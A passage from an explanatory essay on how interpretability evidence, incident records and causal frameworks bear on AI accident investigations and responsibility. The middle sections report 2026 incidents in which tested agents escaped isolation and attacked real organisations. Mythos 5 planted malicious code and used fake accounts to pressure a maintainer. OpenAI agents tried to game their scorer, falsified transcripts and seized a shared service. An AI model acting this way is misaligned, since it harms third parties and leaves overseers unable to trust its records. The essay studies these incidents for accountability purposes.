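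The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and they didn't change any conclusions at its request. Their criticism is perhaps more credible because they agreed with Anthropic's overall rating.

The argument that a model is incapable of hidden sabotage gets weaker as models become more capable. A developer that can no longer make this argument will need better evidence that the model isn't inclined to attempt sabotage, or that safeguards would stop it. Behaviour in tests is poor evidence of a model's inclinations, because a model that could hide its plans could presumably also recognise many of the tests. Interpretability is therefore likely to matter more in future reports than it did in this one.

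That may be fairly soon. Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up AI research enough to double the earlier pace of progress. By the time its models reach the threshold, the company plans to have alignment assessments that make meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic judged that its July models were still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much deeper access to company data. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

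Assessments of other companies' models have also used explanations, mainly reasoning traces. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped it judge that the model probably wasn't deliberately underperforming in tests. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist from METR like the one METR later gave Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that extended METR's work to agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

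Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can do much to check safety cases yet. She works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. She would rather companies and investigators produce and publish much more evidence so that other scientists can judge it. For interpretability, this would mean publishing failed searches and error rates as well as the features found.

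### False confidence from partial understanding

In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of using the field's methods for safety. Guarantees that depend on an incomplete understanding of the model may fail unexpectedly. They still think developers need these methods, since safety measures based on behaviour can fail against a model that deceives its testers.

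Dictionary learning has several known faults that could make a monitor like the one in Grosse's sketch unreliable. The survey describes features that split into narrower ones, appear in duplicate, or change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. It also describes absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Suppose researchers find a feature that fires when a model deceives someone, and check it on a few hundred examples. A separate feature for forged invoices might have absorbed those cases, so that the general feature doesn't fire on them. A monitor that relies on the general feature would then miss forged invoices, even though the researchers' label was right for nearly every example they had checked.

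How much a clean result is worth depends on how likely the method was to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and a search of its internals finds nothing. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it detects such tendencies with probability d, the chance that the model has one after all is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous feature, and a search for it finds nothing. If the search had a 95% chance of detecting the feature when present, the clean result lowers the 10% to about 0.6%, but if the detection rate was 50%, only to about 5.3%. A developer who assumes the 95% rate when the true rate is 50% will underestimate the risk almost tenfold, even if every feature the search did find was real.

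Developers can estimate d by planting a hidden tendency in a model and asking a team to find it. Anthropic cited such trials in its 2025 report, but METR thought they showed little about subtle misalignment. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success was unsurprising, especially when they could see the training data. A more informative trial would plant faults that rarely appear and withhold the training data from the auditors.

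## What must an investigation know after harm?

If a doctor follows the ventilator network's advice and removes a breathing tube too early, a feature attribution might show that the advice depended mainly on light sedation and a good oxygen reading. An investigator would also want to know whether the oxygen reading belonged to this patient, whether the doctor saw a warning, and why the hospital was using the network on that ward.

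### The record an investigator needs

Even the attribution is possible only if somebody kept the right records. If the supplier has updated the network since the accident, running the patient's readings through the new version explains that version's output rather than the advice given at the time.

| Record | What it could settle in the ventilator case |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their times and sources | Whether the network received this patient's current readings |
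| Outputs | What the network advised, and with what confidence |
| Model version | Whether this was the network the hospital had tested |
| Settings | Which cut-off separated "wait" from "remove the tube", and whether anyone had changed it |
| Human actions | Who saw the advice, what they did, and how long they took |
| Warnings | Whether the system flagged an unusual reading, and whether anyone silenced the alert |
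| Earlier decisions | Who chose the cut-off, approved the network for this ward, and cancelled the staff training |

Software can log most of this automatically. The earlier decisions are in minutes, emails and contracts, or only in people's memories.

With the inputs, version and settings, an investigator can rerun the network and check that it gives the same advice. Entering the correct oxygen reading then shows whether the wrong one changed the advice, but not who was responsible for the harm. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so each rerun may go differently. The original transcript, a log of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, records only one possible run. Investigators therefore have to repeat the run many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

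### Event recorders and the ethical black box

An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. Many cars have a simpler event data recorder, which typically stores the speed, throttle and braking for a few seconds before a crash. It can show that the driver never braked, but not what the driver-assistance software had detected. UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems require a further record of when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it.

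In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box" to continuously record what the machine sensed and did, along with relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that without this record, investigators might be unable to find out why a robot caused an accident, so nobody could be held to account. If a care robot failed to call for help after someone fell, the record could show whether the robot had missed the fall or had detected it but failed to send the call.

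A decision is easiest to log when software makes it at a definite point, such as when a rule selects "call for help" from a list of actions. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such point. Its recorder can keep the images, the commands and the model version, and investigators can apply explanation methods later, though the explanations may not faithfully describe how the network produced the commands.

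Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For investigators, the levels broadly rise from no provision, through recordings of what the system did, to records of its decisions and the reasons for them. A buyer can therefore specify a level and test whether a product meets it, which is more useful than asking for a "transparent" robot. The standard leaves the choice of level to whoever assesses the risks of a particular system. A high level makes an investigation easier, but the conclusions may still be wrong because a logged reason may be false.

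### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that it also seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

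The most detailed record of the crash was nearly missing from the case. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the car. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then found the copy on its servers. A lawyer for Tesla said the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, but the plaintiffs struggled to prove that this evidence existed until they had their own technical help.

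Both sides could use the data. The plaintiffs' experts argued that the car had detected the vehicle parked ahead but did not brake or tell McGee to take over. Tesla pointed to his foot on the accelerator and his search for the phone. A perfect explanation of the car's outputs would not have settled the argument, because the plaintiffs also objected to where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and how it described the system to them. Electrek notes that the jury saw internal Tesla evidence and considered the company's marketing.

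In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that punitive damages had no legal basis when the jury had found the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending, so the court could still reduce or eliminate what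 Tesla owes.

### Four intrusions from a misconfigured test

In 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking skills broke into the systems of real organisations. The agents' transcripts include a running account of what they were doing and why, which investigators cannot get from a crashed car.

Anthropic described four such intrusions in its September assessment, involving four Claude models and seven test runs. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic said neither it nor the outside partner that built the tests had known about the misconfiguration. It also called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that judgement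 and regretted making claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

The most worrying run involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic showed the evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs, but seems to have interpreted them differently once it was committed to a plan.

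The team then restarted the run from several points, making changes to see what would have stopped the model.

| Change before the rerun | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | The model wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but took the harmful step about as often as before |
| Added a flat statement that the connection led to the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
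| Reminded the model which systems were in scope, immediately before the action | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

The reruns are better evidence than the reasoning trace. If the model had acted mainly because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, signs of reality that changed what it wrote should also have changed what it did. But the reruns aren't exact copies of the incident, because another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems. They also began partway through, after the model had started on that course of action.

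Evidence from inside the network added less. Anthropic used its tool for turning activations into text and a second method, and found only weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. It put more trust in the reasoning traces and the model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience with them. But those answers varied with the wording of the prompt. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, and 13% otherwise.

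The other runs had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. The model attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it was on the real internet, but it carried on in most reruns. The original transcript alone would have made that model look safer than it was.

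Some of the causes lay outside the models. People had written prompts that wrongly said the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. They had also switched off the usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, and the reruns help explain what they did there.

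### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, contained the incident within about an hour, and then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across ten runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

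Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as accepting that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. But if Mythos 5's 43 runs belong to the same set of 122, the choice of model also seems to have mattered a great deal. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, while all the other models together did so in one of 79. The configuration gave every model the opportunity, so it can't explain that difference by itself.

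*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to study the model's part. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results.

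AISI also had to change its own practices, and none of the changes required an explanation of the model's behaviour. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how AISI designs tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the incidents happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

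The transcripts help explain why. Many agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they began looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts the emphasis somewhat differently in its technical report, writing that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Explaining any single agent's output would have revealed little about how hundreds of them divided up the work.

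Some transcripts were unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they looked for ways to alter them. They falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Records of what agents do therefore have to be stored where the agents can't write to them, and investigators need a second record for comparison, such as network logs.

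Other evidence concerns what people at OpenAI knew and did. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
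- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down. Cyber tests resumed two days later.
- Between July 11 and 13, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

The report adds that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how important the message board was. The internal model that drove most of the attack had also been trained while the earlier board existed. An investigator who asked only why the agents attacked would miss at least two occasions when people might have prevented the attack.

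Hugging Face had begun its own investigation without knowing whose model was responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial models refused to analyse the logs because of the attack commands in them, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own machines. The logs showed what the intruder had done, but OpenAI had the evidence needed to identify its models and examine their reasoning.

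### Why did later models behave better?

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 intrusion and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single root cause for the original behaviour, but suggested that changes to training explained the improvement. In one experiment, more alignment training reduced the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of continuing.

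XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, if it treats a simulated attack as harmless. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated.

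Investigators could compare the models on runs with no sign of such suspicion in the trace or inside the network. If the newer models still did better, the case for training would be stronger, though signs of suspicion are easy to miss. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems.

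Newer models have not always done better. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Who controlled the evidence?

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, could redact non-public information, and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Because there was so much text, METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

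OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but after METR's team raised questions about gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who rely on companies to invite them back have a reason to be tactful in their reports, even when their findings are honest.

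Outside scrutiny can improve a developer's own account. Anthropic missed the fourth intrusion when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then found it while assembling material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of what the model wrote. They would need access to the same model to check the reruns, and to its internals to check the interpretability results.

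Even when investigators have deep access, readers may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its findings, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed.

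AISI was better placed to check Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 because it had run the original tests and could carry out its own experiments on the model. However, it was investigating itself when it examined the configuration. It also can't count on access to later models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

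METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate subcommittee hearing on such incidents in September. A body that can compel documents and testimony could question the staff who let the June test continue, as well as read what the agents wrote.

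## Does finding the cause settle who is responsible?

Investigators with access to the logs, the model and the staff might find out everything that led to an accident, but some of the people whose actions contributed would have done nothing wrong. NHS England advises staff who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people strongly associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can understand how an accident came about without talking about causes. They would keep the word but be stricter about what people conclude from it.

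"Unravelling Responsibility for AI" puts every claim about responsibility in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", then distinguishes who A is, what O is, and which sense of "responsible" applies. A can be an AI system, a person or an institution. O can be an output of the system, something a person or institution decided, did or failed to do, or a consequence such as a death. Each sense of "responsible" has its own conditions.

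| Sense | What has to be true of A |
|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O |
| Role | A had a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O |
| Legal: negligence | A owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers |
| Legal: crime | A did what the law forbids, usually with intention, recklessness or knowledge |
| Moral: attributability | A caused O, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
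| Moral: accountability | All of the previous row, and A fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care |

If O is attributable to someone, it is fair to ask for their reasons, but they deserve blame only if they also meet the last condition. Being a cause is never enough for legal or moral responsibility, though it is normally necessary. One exception is that an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee committed. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also accepts that some forms of moral responsibility don't always involve causation.

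### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues apply their scheme to an invented accident. A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is going to hit a crewed vessel. The connection fails before the operator can send a command, so the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on the cameras because nobody has maintained them properly. The ship's neural network learned to cope with some loss of image quality, but these images are too poor for it to classify the other vessel in time, so the ship doesn't turn. The other crew realise this too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

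To identify the causes, Porter and colleagues use the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which comes from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Richard Wright. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

Here the causes that pass the test include the lost connection, the missing command, the dirty cameras and the network's failure to classify the other vessel. The rain passes too, though Porter and colleagues left the weather out of their first diagram as a matter of judgement. The test doesn't rank causes, so the network's failure moments before the impact counts no more than the manufacturer's decision, perhaps years earlier, that the system was safe to install.

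A simpler test asks whether the collision would have happened without a given factor. It gives the same answers here, but it breaks down when causes overlap. Suppose the network had never learned to recognise a vessel from that angle and would have missed it even through clean cameras. Suppose also that the salt was thick enough to defeat any network. Then

collision = M AND (S OR N)

where M means that no command arrives, S that salt covers the cameras, and N that the network has this blind spot. The owner could truthfully claim that cleaning the cameras wouldn't have helped, and the manufacturer that a better network wouldn't have helped. On the simpler test, neither the salt nor the blind spot would be a cause. The NESS test counts both, because M and S are together sufficient and so are M and N.

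*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalizes the test with equations of this kind and treats an "OR" as two separate causal laws. An investigator still has to find out which equation is right.

### Who was at fault?

The remote operator had a legal duty to steer clear of the other vessel and didn't do it. But without a connection, the operator had no control over that omission, so Porter and colleagues conclude that the operator isn't morally responsible for it. They then ask whether the operator could have done anything else. If the operator had time to warn the other crew and didn't, that is a separate omission, for which the operator may well be to blame.

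Porter and colleagues say a duty must also be reasonable, meaning that it is clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital's contract could require a doctor to check every recommendation from the ventilator network, but a doctor covering two wards at night may be unable to do so.

The ship's owner is harder to excuse than the operator. Owners have a duty to maintain their cameras, this owner could have had them cleaned, and anyone who runs ships knows that salt dirties them. It still matters who within the company was at fault. The maintenance staff may have been careless, or managers may have pressed them to save time and money.

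The manufacturer is the hardest to judge. It approved the system knowing that a trained network will always fail to classify some obstacles. Whether this was a fault depends on how high a failure rate a careful manufacturer would accept. Porter and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. If the manufacturer did everything a careful company would do, it is not at fault for the network's failure, even though that failure is a cause of the deaths. The case may then leave a responsibility gap.

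Liability may also depend on what is easiest to prove. Tracing the network's failure back through its suppliers could be extremely complicated, so the families may be tempted to sue whoever made or maintained the cameras instead. A convincing explanation of the failure could therefore change whom they sue, even though it wouldn't change how careless anyone had been.

### Can the AI system be to blame?

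Although the ship's network was a cause of the deaths, Porter and colleagues exclude it from liability and blame. Their position on liability is a fairly safe description of current law. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against doing so, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026).

Some scholars want to change this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes proposals to create a legal entity for a car's automated driving system, which could help settle liability when neither the driver nor the manufacturer could have predicted what the car did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that maritime law already lets authorities arrest and sue a ship, and suggests something similar for AI agents whose owners nobody can identify. This would give the families something to claim against without requiring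 anyone to believe that the agent itself was to blame.

There are also practical objections to treating a model as a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the question of which copy would be the legal person when many are running. If a hundred ships used the same network, it isn't obvious whether a court would be penalising one or all of them.

The moral half is more controversial. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List argues that this kind of reasoning sets too high a standard. Judges hold people responsible without asking whether they could have broken the laws of nature. In his view, a system has free will in the sense that matters, whatever its hardware, if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent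 with goals, several possible actions, and control over which one it takes. He doesn't claim that any current system qualifies.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) defends the more common view. It argues that language models turn inputs into outputs probabilistically and have no intentions or commitments of their own, so people can judge the outputs right or wrong without holding the models responsible.

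Even on List's view, responsibility requires more than free will. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List also requires knowledge, control, and the capacity to make moral judgements and respond to them. The ship's system obviously lacks that capacity. Claude Mythos 5 is a less obvious case, since it could say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. But it often attacked anyway, and List requires a system to act on such judgements as well as make them.

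List compares a system's designer to the parent of an adult, who helped to make that person but isn't normally responsible for what they do. It's a good reminder that creating a system doesn't settle who is responsible for its actions. The comparison fits the ship's manufacturer less well, because a manufacturer, unlike a parent, tests what it makes and sells it as safe for use at sea. List also accepts that designers, owners and operators have responsibilities of their own, including due diligence before a system goes into use.

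### Putting a number on responsibility

The NESS test gives a yes-or-no answer, but people often feel that some causes matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure this. If a factor is a cause of an outcome, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

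Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1.

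*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the numbers don't have to add up to 1. In the 6 to 5 election they add up to 6, so a court would need some further rule to divide damages with them.

Responsibility scores also depend on how someone describes the situation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election in which one person controls eight votes, another controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. If the first person can split the eight votes evenly, the second person's three could become decisive, so the second person's score is 1/2. If the eight votes have to stay together, the other three cannot change the result, and the score is 0.

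Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because people act without knowing everything. They take each situation that a person thought possible before acting, work out the degree of responsibility in it, and average the results:

blame = sum of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

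The same calculation works for the owner of the ship. Suppose the owner, before sending it out with dirty cameras, thought that there was a 95% chance of no collision, a 4% chance of one in which the salt would be decisive, and a 1% chance of one in which the network would have missed the other vessel anyway. The owner's degree of blame is

0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.045

An owner who had never thought about salt would score 0, so ignorance seems to be an excuse under this measure. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what a person should have believed. They describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, the degree of blame is 0. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood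 pressure, and on that basis the degree of blame is high. The formula doesn't determine which set of beliefs to use, and the two sides in a negligence case often disagree about this.

### A high score without any fault

The ship example shows that degree of responsibility does not measure fault. In the original story, the missing command and the dirty cameras each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing either would have prevented the collision. But the owner had neglected the cameras, while the operator could do nothing about the missing command.

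If the network also had the blind spot, the scores would be an even worse guide to fault. The salt would score 1/2, because clean cameras would make a difference only if the blind spot were also removed. The missing command would still score 1. The owner's neglect would be just as bad, but its score would have halved because another company's product was also defective.

In defining degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other actions that person could have taken, though they accept that moral questions require both. Their definition could therefore give the same degree of blame to an owner who could have cleaned the cameras in ten minutes and one who left them dirty to answer a distress call. It also has no term for duty.

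American tort law doesn't follow the measure either. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle worth $100, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Under the measure, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But if one thrower has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other under the doctrine of joint and several liability.

### What an explanation of the network can supply

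Since nobody can read the ship's network, investigators would need some explanation of it to find out whether the blind spot existed. A counterfactual explanation would be the most useful. They could replace the recorded images with realistic clean ones and rerun the same version of the network. If it now recognised the other vessel, the salt had made the difference. If it still failed, they could clean up the images further or change the angle to see what else was wrong. A heat map of the original images would help much less, because it wouldn't show what the network would have done with better ones.

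| What has to be settled | What an explanation of the network can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whether the network would have recognised the vessel through clean cameras | Why the connection failed, and whether the ship could still have turned in time |
| Degree of responsibility | Whether the salt and the blind spot were each enough to defeat the network | The rest of the causal model |
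| Duty | Nothing | Laws, contracts and job descriptions |
| Control | Little, beyond whether different settings would have helped | Connection logs, staffing, and who could change the settings |
| Knowledge | What tests of the network could have revealed | Test reports, warnings and emails |
| Standard of care | Whether an affordable check would have exposed the weakness | What careful owners and manufacturers do |

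Mukherjee and Chang think evidence about an AI system can go further than this. They propose that courts use its observable behaviour and design to judge the people behind it, without treating the system as a person. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care.

The last of these seems the most promising. If the ship had no fallback for bad images, such as slowing down, somebody either chose to leave it out or failed to think of it, and a court can compare the design with those of other manufacturers. Foresight is more doubtful. Even if the network calculated a high risk of collision ten seconds before the impact, that wouldn't show that anyone at the company had foreseen such an accident when they approved the system.

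The date of an explanation can matter as much as its content. Suppose a feature attribution shows that the network relied almost entirely on its cameras, even when the radar was working well. If the manufacturer had that result on file before approving the system, the result is strong evidence that the company knew about the weakness. If investigators produced it after the collision, it shows at most what the manufacturer could have found out, and a court would still have to decide whether a careful company would have looked.

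## Do explanations close responsibility gaps?

If the crewless ship's manufacturer was as careful as anyone could expect, the families of the dead may have nobody to blame for the network's failure. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create cases like this, which he called responsibility gaps.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Andreas Matthias's argument as a dilemma. People can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have knowledge of it and control over it. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings is very hard to predict or control. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no person will be responsible for what they do.

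Explanations seem to offer a way to close responsibility gaps, because they would give people some of the knowledge that Matthias thought they would lack. Whether they do depends on who lacks the knowledge, when they get it, and what they can do with it.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
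| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable road crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
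| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers or managers who think only about the technical benefits |

An explanation of the model would most obviously help the doctor, who could pass it on to the patient. It would help the government less, because the public may also want to know why officials bought the system and who decided how to use it. Engineers who understand their model are better able to prevent harm, and the 4TU post on explanations for engineers connects that work with active responsibility. But they also need to care about the harm, and their managers need to let them fix problems.

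Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accuse some supporters of explainable AI of "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone will solve a moral and social problem. They point out that bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, because many people can each contribute a little to a harm that none of them foresaw. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and making a model easier to understand wouldn't remove it.

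Others doubt there is a gap at all. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. In his view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. After a crash involving an autonomous lorry, the engineers, the testers and the designers of the warning display might all owe one too. They need not understand the network in detail, since an honest statement that they took every precaution may be enough. This is a plausible reply to worries about moral accountability, but it leaves the culpability gap open because none of these people deserves blame.

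### The case for giving reasons

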